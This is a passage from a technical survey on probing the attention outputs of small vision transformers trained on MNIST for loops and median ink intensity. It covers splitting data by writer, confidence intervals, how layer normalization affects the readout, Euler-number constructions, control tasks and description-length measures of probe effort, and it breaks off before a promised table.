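where $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ set the strength of the two effects. High-scoring tokens draw mostly on other high-scoring tokens, so they pull further ahead. Take 16 tokens with scores of 2, 1 and fourteen zeros, and let $\lambda=1$ and $\gamma=0.5$. After one step the scores are about 2.73, 1.39 and 0.19. The gap between the top two has grown from 1 to 1.34, and the gap below them from 1 to only 1.20. After many steps attention settles on the most extreme tokens and the relative differences among the top scores fade, but in the models tested the strong tail appears before that happens.

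The maximum uses no more trained weights than the mean, so extra parameters cannot explain its advantage, as they might for learned pooling. But taking the maximum is a nonlinear step that the probe itself performs. The advantage may also not carry over to loops, because the image concepts were mostly objects and materials that a single patch can show. A loop spans several patches and would first have to be gathered into one token. For intensity, the maximum is a poor choice because the target is the typical brightness of the ink.

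### Splitting by image and by writer

The probe must be tested on images it was not trained on, and ideally none of the probe's training or test images were used to train the network. The network has fitted the labels of its own training images, so their activations may separate the digits more cleanly than those of new images.

The probe needs to be tested on digits by people whose handwriting was not in its training data. One person may close every 6 while another leaves every 6 open, so a probe that picks up their handwriting would score well on new digits by the same people. In *Cold Case*, Yadav and Bottou (2019) traced MNIST digits to their original writers, which makes it possible to separate training and test images by writer. They also reconstructed 50,000 test images that the makers of MNIST had never distributed, and called the resulting dataset QMNIST.

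In *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, Wagstaff (2025) counts 539 writers in the training set and 535 different writers in the test set. The test set count must include the reconstructed images, because Yadav and Bottou found that only 250 high school students and 48 census employees wrote the 10,000 public test images. The 48 employees wrote almost half of them.

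The official split puts no writer in both the training and test sets, but a validation set taken from the training images usually shares writers with the images left for training. Each writer contributed about 111 images, so a random split puts images from nearly every writer in both sets. Using the last 10,000 images for validation also mixes writers, because the students' digits are in random order through most of the file. Putting all of a writer's images in the same set avoids this overlap. *Multiple Instance Verification* (2024) did this when it divided the test set into validation and test images.

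### Fitting the probe and choosing the layer

Logistic regression with a penalty minimizes

$$\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\sum_i \ell_i ,$$

where $\ell_i$ is the cross-entropy loss on image $i$ and a smaller $C$ means a stronger penalty. The sum grows with the number of images, so the same $C$ penalizes less on a larger training set. The penalty also depends on the scale of the activations. To remove that effect, the researcher subtracts the mean of each number and divides by its standard deviation, computing both on the probe's training images only.

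In their larger study, Odonnat and colleagues standardized in this way and used $C=1$ for every probe, with at most 1,000 steps of the L-BFGS optimizer. A fixed $C$ is practical when training tens of thousands of probes, but with only a few it is better to try several values and choose the one with the best validation score.

The classes also need to be balanced when training the loop probe. If 40% of the images have loops, weights of 1.25 for those images and 0.83 for the rest make the two groups count equally. The weighting mainly moves the offset $b$, so it changes accuracy more than AUC. The test set should keep its natural proportions.

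Choosing the layer, attachment point and pooling can also lead to overfitting. Suppose 60 combinations all have a true accuracy of 90%. With 500 test images, each score has a standard error of 1.3 points, and if the errors were independent, the best of the 60 would score about 3 points too high. Real probes share many errors, which reduces the effect but does not remove it. Odonnat and colleagues therefore treat the best location found on test data as an upper bound. Goldberg and colleagues chose both the layer and the threshold on validation data before measuring the test score.

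### Seeds and confidence intervals

Fitting a penalized linear probe to the same data produces the same result every time. A probe that uses learned queries or a maximum can settle on different solutions, so it needs to be trained from several random starts. The network also needs to be trained from several random starts if the claim is about small vision transformers in general rather than one trained copy. Head numbers do not correspond between copies, so head 2 in one network may have the same function as head 4 in another.

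For an error rate $\nu$ on $n$ independent images, Yadav and Bottou use the interval $\nu\pm 2\sqrt{\nu(1-\nu)/n}$. For a probe with 90% accuracy on 12,000 images, the interval would be ±0.55 percentage points. But images by the same writer are not independent. If each writer contributed 112 images and the correlation between a writer's errors were only 0.02, the interval would widen to about ±1 point. A bootstrap over writers accounts for this correlation by drawing writers at random with replacement, recomputing the score each time, and reporting the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

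Comparing two probes on the same images can reveal smaller differences than comparing their separate confidence intervals. In an example from Yadav and Bottou, one classifier makes 200 errors on 10,000 digits and another makes 170, and their intervals overlap. However, 40 digits are misclassified only by the first and 10 only by the second. The difference of 30 is well above the $1.7\sqrt{40+10}\approx12$ needed for 95% confidence. For probes, the bootstrap can compute the difference between the two scores on each draw of writers.

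### A recipe for loops and median ink intensity

Ordinary MNIST is a poor test for intensity. Its gray levels come from resizing scans that were purely black and white, so differences in brightness largely reflect how strokes fell on the pixel grid. The recipe, whose numbers are suggestions, therefore sets the brightness of each image at random.

1. Rescale every image to a median ink intensity drawn evenly between 80 and 220, independently of the digit and its thickness. Then compute both labels from the rescaled image: whether the ink encloses at least one region of background, and the median over the ink pixels.
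2. Train five networks on the 60,000 training images, each from a different random start, and freeze them.
3. Divide the 535 writers of the QMNIST test set into 321 for training the probe, 107 for validation and 107 for testing. That gives about 36,000, 12,000 and 12,000 images.
4. At each of the four layers, save the joined heads, the output after $W_O$, and the residual stream before and after the attention step. For all 17 tokens this takes about 4 gigabytes per network.
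5. Fit a penalized logistic regression for loops and a penalized linear regression for intensity, using the class token and the mean over patches. For loops, also try the maximum. Vary the penalty in powers of ten.
6. For each target, choose the layer, attachment point, pooling and penalty with the best average validation score across the five networks. Use AUC for loops and $R^2$ for intensity.
7. Score the chosen probes once on the test writers. Run any learned pooling separately and give its parameter count.

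| Target | Quantities to report |
|---|---|
| Loop present | AUC; accuracy, next to the share of the more common label; share of images with loops, overall and for each digit |
| Median ink intensity | $R^2$; mean absolute error in gray levels, next to the error from always predicting the mean (about 35 here); standard deviation of the labels |
| Both | Test score of each network with a 95% interval from the bootstrap over writers; mean and range over the five networks; validation scores for every layer, attachment point and pooling; the settings chosen; number of images and writers in each part; score of the same kind of probe on raw pixels |

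## Which visible features can be read from attention outputs?

Mean intensity passes through an attention layer almost unchanged if a head attends evenly to all patches, although layer normalization interferes. Loops are harder to read, but a linear probe can in principle read the Euler number from a small vision transformer. No published study appears to have probed an image transformer for loops or hole counts, so the evidence for loops comes from a derivation and from experiments with related features.

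### Mean intensity under even attention

Consider the first layer, leaving normalization aside for now. Let $x_j$ hold the 49 pixel values of patch $j$, let $E$ be the linear map that turns them into a token, and let $p_j$ be the position vector. If a head with value matrix $W_V$ attends evenly to the 16 patches, its output is

$$o=\frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16}W_V(Ex_j+p_j)=W_VE\,\bar x+W_V\bar p .$$

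Here $\bar x$ is the mean patch, whose 49 entries each average the pixels at one position across the 16 patches. The average of those entries is the mean intensity $m$ of the image. The term $W_V\bar p$ is the same for every image, so the probe's offset can absorb it. A linear probe then gives $m$ exactly if there are weights $w$ with

$$w^{\top}W_VE=\tfrac{1}{49}\mathbf 1^{\top},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is the vector of 49 ones. In other words, some weighted sum of the head's outputs has to put equal weight on every entry of the mean patch.

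The value matrix must therefore preserve the all-ones direction. If $W_VE\mathbf 1=0$, brightening every pixel equally leaves the output unchanged. A typical head preserves this direction only partly, because it keeps just 16 of the 49 directions. If the entries of the mean patch varied independently and equally, a random head would allow an average $R^2$ of 16/49, or about 0.33. $R^2$ should be higher for real digits, since a bright or thick stroke raises many entries together. Four heads that all attend evenly can together keep up to 64 directions, which is generally enough to recover all 49 entries and hence $m$.

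Attention is spread almost evenly whenever the queries or keys are small, as they often are before training. An untrained network may therefore pass this test, which is one reason to compare the score with a random network's.

If the attention weights are uneven but the same for every image, the output is still linear in the pixels and gives a weighted mean intensity. Weights that depend on the image make the output nonlinear, but they can make the median intensity of the ink easier to read. Because attention weights sum to one, a head that attends only to patches with ink averages over those patches, however many there are. A long digit and a short one of the same brightness therefore give similar outputs, although the result still depends on how much of each patch the stroke fills.

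### What layer normalization changes

A standard vision transformer normalizes each token before the attention step. For a token $h$ whose 64 entries have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, layer normalization computes

$$\mathrm{LN}(h)_k=\gamma_k\,\frac{h_k-\mu}{s}+\beta_k ,$$

with learned numbers $\gamma_k$ and $\beta_k$. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation, but dividing by $s$ is not, because $s$ differs from token to token. If a token were simply $Ex_j$, doubling the brightness of its patch would double $h$, $\mu$ and $s$, and the normalized token would stay the same. The attention output would then contain no information about the overall brightness of the ink.

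Because each token includes a position vector, normalization compresses brightness information rather than removing it. A token can be written as $c\,u+p$, where $c$ is the brightness of the patch, $u$ the direction of its ink pattern and $p$ the position vector. As $c$ grows, the token turns from $p$ toward $u$, and normalization preserves that change of direction. If $u$ and $p$ both have mean zero and length 1 and are at right angles, the part of the normalized token along $u$ is proportional to $c/\sqrt{c^2+1}$, which is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.89 for brightnesses of 0.5, 1 and 2.

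Because of the compression, the sum of the patches along $u$ depends on how the ink is spread as well as on intensity. For example, suppose every inked patch in two made-up images shows the same pattern. The first image has four such patches with $c=2$, and the second has eight with $c=1$. Their mean intensities are equal, and without normalization the patches add up to 8 along $u$ in both. After normalization the sums are about 3.6 and 5.7, so a probe that reads this direction would predict a much higher intensity for the second image.

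A larger constant part reduces the problem. If the position vector is ten times as long, the two sums are 0.78 and 0.80, and the readout is again almost linear. Biases in the patch embedding have the same effect, as does the usual MNIST preprocessing, which subtracts a fixed mean and so turns black background into a constant negative value. How well a linear probe can read mean intensity therefore depends partly on the sizes of these constants after training. The residual stream has an advantage because its patch tokens keep the unnormalized $Ex_j$.

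### Building a loop count from local patterns

The Euler number suits this architecture because it is a sum of local counts: ink pixels, minus adjacent pairs, plus solid 2 × 2 blocks. On a black-and-white image with pixel values 0 and 1, simple threshold units can detect the pairs and blocks:

$$\text{pair}=\max(0,\;a+b-1),\qquad \text{block}=\max(0,\;a+b+c+d-3).$$

Each hidden unit in the feedforward network outputs 1 if all its pixels are ink and 0 otherwise. A 7 × 7 patch contains 84 adjacent pairs and 36 blocks, so 120 units are enough for one patch. Such networks are usually four times as wide as the token, which would give 256 units here. The feedforward network writes each patch's total into its token, and a head in the next layer averages the totals by attending evenly to the tokens.

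A network that processes each patch separately misses the adjacent pairs and blocks that lie across patch borders. In a 28 × 28 image, these are 168 of the 1,512 pairs and 153 of the 729 blocks. Suppose the ring of a 0 passes through eight patches. Each patch contains one arc with an Euler number of 1, so the total is 8. If the ring has a small gap exactly at a border, the total is still 8, so the two images differ only in the missing terms. Where a stroke $k$ pixels wide crosses a border, it adds $k$ pairs and $k-1$ blocks, which together contribute $-k+(k-1)=-1$. The closed ring has eight crossings, so its Euler number is 8 − 8 = 0, while the open ring has seven, which gives 8 − 7 = 1.

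Attention can supply the missing pixels. In the first layer, one head could use the position vectors to fetch the left column of the patch to the right, a second could fetch the top row of the patch below, and a third could fetch the corner pixel of the diagonal neighbor. The feedforward network would then need 98 pair units and 49 block units per patch. Each token would have to hold an 8 × 8 block of pixels, which fills all 64 of its numbers. A network could save space by first doing the part of the computation that uses only pixels inside each patch, then keeping only the patch's 24 edge pixels and the 15 fetched ones.

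The second layer's attention output at the class token can therefore contain one sixteenth of the Euler number. If the ink is in one piece, a linear probe only has to distinguish 1/16 from 0 or less. But an isolated gray pixel at 70% brightness would count as 0.7 of a piece, so the network would need units that push gray values toward 0 or 1. It would also need a large constant part to keep normalization from shifting the thresholds.

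This shows only that suitable weights exist. A network trained on digit labels learns whatever helps it classify the digit, and may never compute anything like an Euler number. Training can find suitable weights when the Euler number itself is the target. *Predicting Euler Characteristics and Constructing Topological Structure Using Machine Learning Techniques* (2026) describes a very small network that learned from a single labeled image and then predicted the Euler number of other, more complex images.

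Locating a loop is a different problem from counting loops. *Do Neural Networks for Segmentation Understand Insideness?* (2022) points out that whether a pixel lies inside a closed curve depends on the entire image, not just on the pixel's surroundings. A probe that predicts from each patch token whether the patch lies inside a loop therefore tests for information that the averaging construction does not provide.

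### Attention outputs compared with attention weights

The clearest published comparison of attention outputs and weights concerns objects. In *ConceptAttention*, Helbling, Meral and colleagues (2025) studied Flux, an image generator whose attention layers process text and image patches together. They added words such as "dog" or "grass", whose vectors could take in information from the image patches without changing them. To map where a concept appears, they took the dot product between the word's attention output and that of each patch. They compared these maps with ones made from attention weights and from value vectors on 4,276 photographs, most of which show a single central object.

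| Source of the map | Pixels classified correctly | Mean overlap with the true regions |
|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 83.1% | 71.0% |
| Attention weights | 74.9% | 59.9% |
| Value vectors | 45.8% | 29.7% |

The method trains no probe, so fitting cannot explain why the attention outputs do better. Value vectors did poorly, which suggests that averaging over the image makes words and patches comparable. In line with this, accuracy fell to about 52% when the words could not attend to the image patches.

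The advantage may not hold for every network. Attention weights from DINO, a vision transformer trained without labels, reached 82.0% on the same photographs, only about one percentage point below Flux's outputs. The test also covers named objects, and a network could represent "dog" well without representing brightness or loops.

In *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, probes on attention weights could count shapes but not identify which way an arrow pointed. The paper also probed for color and shape, using synthetic images that contained two to five circles, squares, rectangles or triangles in eight colors. On the held-out 20% of the data, these probes detected shapes more reliably than colors, and were better at confirming a color that was present than at ruling out one that was absent. The model's own answers, however, were more accurate for color (96.8%) than for shape (80.6%).

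That reversal would be expected if the value vectors carry most of the color information. Attention weights can reflect the outline and number of objects without containing their color. Intensity resembles color in this respect, so it is worth probing attention outputs for it. But the comparison is indirect because the study did not probe attention outputs, and its questions about color and shape may have differed in difficulty.

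### Enclosed regions and hole counts

Vision transformers do represent one relation close to enclosure. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes on 25 frozen networks to classify each patch of a photograph as foreground or background. The best probes classified 98% of the patches correctly. The study then applied the same probes, without further training, to random shapes with random colors and textures, surrounded by background. It varied the area of the shapes and kept the smaller ones away from the center so that simple rules based on size and position would not work. The probes beat the baselines on all 25 networks, and many were nearly perfect.

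These probes read the tokens after each layer, not the attention outputs themselves. But a patch from the middle of an evenly colored region looks the same whether the region surrounds another or is surrounded by it, so the information that distinguishes the two cases must come from other patches through attention.

The result does not show whether the networks encode loops, because the study tested solid shapes surrounded by background and not rings, which have background inside the figure. Probes trained directly on the synthetic images could read symmetry much better than the foreground probes could, which suggests that the networks encode symmetry without linking it closely to the foreground. In early layers, the foreground probes worked to some extent on photographs but were near chance on the synthetic shapes.

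Martinez and Ovsjanikov (2026), in *FILTR*, probed for actual hole counts in three-dimensional data. They built 29,517 synthetic objects with zero to ten holes and one to six separate pieces, and sampled 1,024 points from each. They then fitted linear probes to every layer of four frozen transformers that had learned to reconstruct 3D shapes.

| Method | Number of holes | Number of pieces |
|---|---|---|
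| Chance, with balanced labels | about 9% | about 17% |
| Best linear probe on a frozen transformer | 25.9% | 57.2% |
| Best network trained from scratch on the task | 57.7% | 83.3% |

The probes clearly beat chance, but they recovered much less than a network trained for the task. The most accurate hole counts came from the class token in the seventh layer of Point-BERT, whose pooled patch tokens reached at most 22.8%. Counting up to ten holes is harder than detecting one loop, and the best trained network's score of only 57.7% suggests that 1,024 points may leave small holes ambiguous. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how high a score to expect on MNIST, but they show that pretraining on reconstruction does not necessarily make hole counts easy to read.

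### How networks detect closed contours

A network can tell closed contours from open ones without tracing them. In *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) generated images with one main contour of three to nine straight segments, either closed or open, among several short open lines. After training on this task, ResNet-50, a convolutional network, reached 99.95% accuracy, while people reached 88.39%. The network also handled curved contours and contours with more segments, but its accuracy fell almost to chance when the lines changed in width or color.

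Funke and colleagues then trained a network that could use only evidence within squares of 33 × 33 pixels. It still scored close to 90%, often by finding the free end of a short segment, which occurred only in open contours. ResNet-50 probably relied on something else, because it did well on a set of images where this cue failed.

Free ends are more than an accidental cue. For a line drawing in one piece, the number of loops is

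$$1+\frac{J-T}{2},$$

where $T$ is the number of free ends and $J$ the number of three-way junctions, with a crossing counted as two. A 1 has two ends and no junction, so it has 1 − 1 = 0 loops. A 6 has one of each, which gives one loop, and an 8 has a crossing and no ends, which gives two. Like the Euler number, this is a sum of local evidence. A network trained on digits might well learn detectors for stroke ends and junctions, since both help to distinguish digits, and a linear probe could combine them into a good loop score. But the result with line width means that such detectors may work only for strokes like those in the training set.

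Other studies test whether networks treat a shape with gaps as if it were complete, a tendency psychologists call closure. In *Investigating the Gestalt Principle of Closure in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024) trained nine convolutional networks to classify complete polygons with 3 to 12 sides, then tested them on polygons with part of each side missing. Accuracy dropped sharply when only 10% of each side was missing, but stayed well above chance (10% accuracy) until 20–30% was missing. They concluded that the networks do not show closure.

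The same group reached a more mixed result by comparing activations. Zhang, Soydaner and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Closure*, measured

$$\text{closure}=\cos(\text{aligned},\text{complete})-\cos(\text{disordered},\text{complete}),$$

where each term is the cosine similarity between a network's activations for two images. It is positive if triangle fragments that line up resemble a complete triangle more than rotated fragments do. *Neural Networks Trained on Natural Scenes Exhibit Gestalt Closure* (2019) had already checked this measure on networks with known behavior. It was positive for networks trained to separate aligned from disordered fragments and showed no closure in networks trained only to report the background color.

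Seven of the nine networks in *Finding Closure* showed the effect for triangle fragments. Six showed it for Kanizsa triangles, in which three notched disks suggest a triangle that isn't drawn, but the effects were small. On a second measure, based on how easily a network separates pairs of images, eight networks showed the effect for square fragments and five for Kanizsa squares. Only VGG16 and DenseNet-121 passed all four tests. ResNet-50 failed both tests on the first measure and passed both on the second, so the result depends on the measure as well as the network.

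Closure would cause errors in a loop probe. In a network with strong closure, a 6 with a one-pixel gap would produce nearly the same activations as a closed 6, so the probe would tend to classify it as having a loop despite its "no loop" label. The errors would be concentrated among digits with small gaps.

Evidence for closure in transformers is more limited. *From Local Cues to Global Percepts* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examined transformers trained to fill in hidden patches. In some attention heads, the main directions of variation separated a Kanizsa triangle from its background when the disks were aligned, but not when they were misaligned. This comes close to reading a closed shape from attention outputs, but the evidence is a set of example images without a score. In *Learning Perceptual Rules in a Fragmented Visual World* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026), rotating only distant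 segments of a contour changed the network's reconstruction of a hidden segment, so the network used more than the neighboring segments. But it also kept completing an irregular contour with up to 12 extra openings cut in it, so it may be continuing lines rather than closing shapes.

The training images also matter. Li, Lin and colleagues continued training one copy of the network on 100,000 photographs and another on versions of the same photographs with scrambled object structure. On Kanizsa figures, the first copy's completed edges matched the expected outline with an F1 score of 0.52, compared with 0.26 for the second. Results from photographs may therefore not carry over to a network trained only on digits.

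### Enclosure in current multimodal models

Large models that take both images and text still make many mistakes about enclosure. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 such models on 13 kinds of task about topological relations. In one, the model sees sheep among nested fences and must work out, for example, which can escape. In another, it must count the holes through a solid board. The main set has 300 images per task, and a larger set of mostly easier images has about 700 per task.

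| | Sheep, main set | Holes, main set | Sheep, larger set | Holes, larger set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 35.3% | 33.3% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 42.3% | 25.3% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.3% | 26.3% | 78.3% | 80.1% |
| Chance | 5.5% | 6.7% | not given | not given |
| People | not tested | not tested | 97.7% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's score for counting holes fell from 80.1% to 26.3% between the two sets, so a single score is weak evidence of whether a model can count holes. The scores measure answers rather than activations, so they do not show whether the image encoder or the language model failed. Ge and colleagues classified a sample of Gemini 3.1 Pro's wrong answers on the reasoning tasks and found that 58.9% came from misreading the image, so an encoder failure is plausible for many of them.

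Ge and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, on examples of the tasks, and its score on the sheep task, which tests enclosure, rose from 9.4% to 58.2%. Its score on mazes, where it has to follow a path across the whole image, rose only from 9.2% to 13.5%. When they trained it on four other tasks but not the sheep task, its sheep score stayed at 8.9%. The model evidently learned visual patterns specific to the fences, such as which layer of fence surrounds a sheep, rather than a general notion of enclosure.

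## How much of a good score is the probe's own work?

A probe with enough inputs can fit any labels at all. A linear probe on $d$ numbers has $d$ weights and an offset, so requiring it to output exactly $+1$ or $-1$ on $d+1$ images gives $d+1$ linear equations in $d+1$ unknowns:

$$w\cdot h_i+b=y_i,\qquad i=1,\dots,d+1.$$

If the activations are in general position (for example, no three on a line and no four in a plane), these equations have a solution for every choice of labels, so a flat boundary can split the images into any two groups. Joining all 17 tokens of the small MNIST transformer gives 1,088 numbers per image, and larger networks can give thousands. A perfect fit to 100 images is therefore not evidence that the activations encode loops, because the same probe could fit labels assigned by coin flips.

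The number of image labels a linear probe can memorize has a fairly sharp limit. With 64 inputs, a probe can fit every labeling of 65 images, half of the labelings of 130, and fewer than one in a million of the labelings of 200. A probe trained on thousands of images therefore has practically no chance of memorizing their labels. Testing on new images would also reveal memorization, since a probe fitted to labels assigned by coin flip scores about 50% on them.

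Neither precaution helps if the probe memorizes something that the training and test images share. If the activations form one tight cluster per digit, the probe only has to separate ten cluster centers, far below the limit of 65 points. It can then learn an arbitrary yes or no for each digit and still score almost perfectly on new images.

### Control tasks for words

Language researchers met this problem early because the same words recur in training and test sentences. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a pretrained language model. For comparison, they built a control task in which each distinct word has a random tag, drawn from the same 45 tags with roughly the same frequencies, and keeps that tag in every context. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying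 the word and memorizing its tag. Its best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus correct guesses on the rest.

Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
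| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

A hidden layer of 1,000 units raised accuracy by 0.1 points on parts of speech and 21.6 points on random tags, so most of its extra capacity was useful only for memorizing. Dropout, which switches off random units during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, lowered the one-layer probe's selectivity from 4.5 to 4.1. Shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units worked much better and barely reduced accuracy. On a harder task, predicting which other word each word depends on grammatically, the large one-layer probe did slightly better on the random version (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%).

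Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but its selectivity was 26.0 on the first and 31.4 on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe predict parts of speech. Choosing a loop layer by accuracy alone could similarly favor the layer where digits, rather than loops, are easiest to tell apart.

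### Random groupings of digits

Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. Whole images pose the same difficulty, but in MNIST the digit class can take the place of the word. A researcher can give each of the ten classes a random binary label, train the same kind of probe on these labels, and compare its accuracy with the loop probe's.

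The random labels should mark about as many images "yes" as the real labels do. If loops occur mainly in 0, 6, 8 and 9, each control should also label four digits "yes". There are 210 ways to choose four digits out of ten, including the loop group itself. Linear probes on 64 numbers train quickly enough to run the other 209 and see how much the control score varies. Because 24 of those groupings share three digits with the loop group and so nearly match the loop task, the full range of scores is more informative than the score from one random grouping.

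Suppose the loop probe scores 97% and the probes on random groupings average 98% (illustrative numbers). Selectivity is then minus one point. Since those probes do slightly better on groupings that correspond to nothing visible, digit identity alone could explain the whole 97%, and the score is not strong evidence that the attention outputs encode loops.

This result would not show that the network lacks a representation of loops. Loop labels are a little harder to predict than any fixed grouping of the digits, because some 4s have loops and some 6s do not. Even a network with an excellent loop detector could have a selectivity near zero, since both scores would be close to 100%.

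The control score, too, depends on both the probe and the representation. Hewitt and Liang assumed that a representation cannot encode random labels, so any success in predicting them must come from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions that assumption. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, reached 74.48% on random tags, although other tests in the study suggested it was the most selective method. The assumption is plainly too strong for digits, because training separates the ten classes, which makes every grouping of them easy to read. A high control score on MNIST therefore reflects both how clearly the network separates digits and how freely the probe can combine them.

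A probe with fewer inputs can fit fewer arbitrary labelings. With only three directions in activation space, a flat boundary can produce 260 of the 1,024 possible labelings of ten centers in general position, or about a quarter. With nine directions it can produce all of them. A probe that still separates loops with three directions, where most random groupings fail, would give much better evidence than one that needs all 64. The researcher has to choose the directions without using the loop labels, for example by taking those with the most variance.

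A stricter control shuffles the loop labels among MNIST images of the same digit. This keeps the link between loops and digits and breaks only the link to the individual image. A probe that does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones is using information in the activations beyond the digit's identity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a similar control for probes that predict whether patching a hidden state from a language model's chain of reasoning will succeed, which depends partly on the state's position in the chain. The paper shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, and also runs a control that gives every position a random label. All 50 probes in the main analysis did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, with an average AUC advantage of 0.284 for one language model and 0.263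 for another.

### Should the probe be simple or strong?

When a linear probe succeeds, much of its success comes from the representation, because a weighted sum can compute very little by itself. Alain and Bengio, who compared probes to thermometers, chose linear ones partly for this reason. Hewitt and Liang instead compared probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials. Barez and colleagues still recommend the least expressive probe that works. They warn that a highly nonlinear probe may construct a property that is merely computable from the activations, and they ask for extra checks when a linear probe fails and a nonlinear one succeeds.

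The opposing view comes from Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They define probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation $R$ reduces uncertainty about the feature $T$:

$$I(T;R)=H(T)-H(T\mid R).$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the feature before seeing the activations, and $H(T\mid R)$ is what remains afterward. Nobody can compute the remaining uncertainty directly, but a probe's cross-entropy loss is never below it on average, so

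$$I(T;R)\;\ge\;H(T)-\text{loss of the probe}.$$

A better probe raises this lower bound, bringing it closer to the true value. Suppose 40% of the images have loops, so $H(T)$ is about 0.97 bits, and a linear probe has a loss of 0.25 bits while a nonlinear probe has a loss of 0.12. The linear result shows that the activations carry at least 0.72 bits about loops, and the nonlinear result raises that minimum to 0.85. Reporting only the linear result would underestimate the information. This view does not distinguish between a probe that learns the task and a representation that contains the answer.

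Weak probes can miss information that a network has stored. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white scored only 62–75%, but they reached 99% when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move. The network had stored the information in a form that did not match the researchers' first definition of the feature.

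Pimentel and colleagues also object to control tasks themselves. The best solution to the random-tag task is a lookup table, so maximizing selectivity favors probes that are bad at memorizing, and they see no reason to penalize memorization when it is part of knowing a language. They propose control functions instead, which simplify the representation and leave the labels alone. The gain is the information lost in the simplification:

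$$G=I(T;R)-I(T;c(R)).$$

In their experiments, $c$ reduces a word's vector in context to the word itself. For digits, $c$ could reduce the activations to the digit class, and $G$ would then be the information about loops that the activations hold beyond what the class provides. Despite the dispute over the two kinds of control, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* that they are equivalent as long as the control is random.

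Pimentel and colleagues argue for using the strongest probe, but they also prove a result that limits what such a probe can show. Processing an input cannot add information about the feature. If different inputs also always produce different activations, no information is lost, so every layer contains exactly as much information about the feature as the input does. The pixels determine the loop label, so all 0.97 bits are in the image and in every layer that keeps the images distinct, whether or not the network is trained. A perfect probe would measure 0.97 bits in all of them and reveal nothing about the network.

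In practice, even strong probes fail to extract all the information in a representation. Pimentel and colleagues compared vectors from BERT, a language model that takes context into account, with fastText vectors, which are fixed for each word. For parts of speech, the estimated gain from context was positive in only five of eleven languages and negative in several others. The true gain can't be negative, because BERT's vectors also identify the word. The estimates were negative because the probes had too little data to extract everything. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the field should measure how easily a probe can extract information, but they leave open how to do so.

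For loops in attention outputs, ease of extraction is more useful to measure than the amount of information, which is known in advance. A low linear score is still weak evidence that the loops are not encoded, so a small nonlinear probe is a sensible second test. Comparisons between networks may depend less on the choice of probe. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) reconstructed the input of convolutional layers from their output, using linear decoders and progressively wider nonlinear ones. Wider decoders recovered more wherever the layer compressed its input, but the choice of decoder affected whether the pretrained layer or a random one allowed better reconstruction in only 2 of 20 cases.

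### Measuring effort by description length

*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) offers a way to measure how easily a feature can be extracted from activations. In its setup, Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. Without a probe, 1,000 yes-or-no labels take 1,000 bits. With a good probe, Alice sends only the bits needed to resolve the probe's remaining uncertainty about the labels. But Bob needs the probe too, so the total number of bits depends on both its accuracy and its complexity.

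The online code includes the cost of the probe without sending any weights. Alice sends a first block of $t_1$ labels at full price. Both then train the same probe on those labels, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue to the end:

$$L=t_1\log_2K-\sum_{i=1}^{S-1}\log_2 p_{\theta_i}\!\left(y_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\mid h_{t_i+1:t_{i+1}}\right).$$

$K$ is the number of possible labels, $S$ the number of blocks, $t_i$ the number of labels sent by the end of block $i$, and $p_{\theta_i}$ the probe trained on those labels. A feature that takes many examples to learn costs more, even if the final accuracy is the same. The numbers below are illustrative:

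| Labels sent | Bits per label, easy feature | Bits per label, hard feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 201–400 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 401–800 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 280 bits | 390 bits |

Both probes end at the same loss, so their accuracies may well be equal, but the hard feature costs 110 bits more.

A second version, the variational code, charges for the weights directly. It treats each weight as uncertain and adds the cost of specifying the weights to the usual loss:

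$$L=\mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\alpha)-\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\beta}\sum_i\log_2p_\theta(y_i\mid h_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the distribution of weights that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand, $\beta$ is the distribution after training, and KL measures how far $\beta$ is from $\alpha$. Weights that need little precision take few bits to send.

Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers. The table gives accuracy and the length of the online code in thousands of bits.

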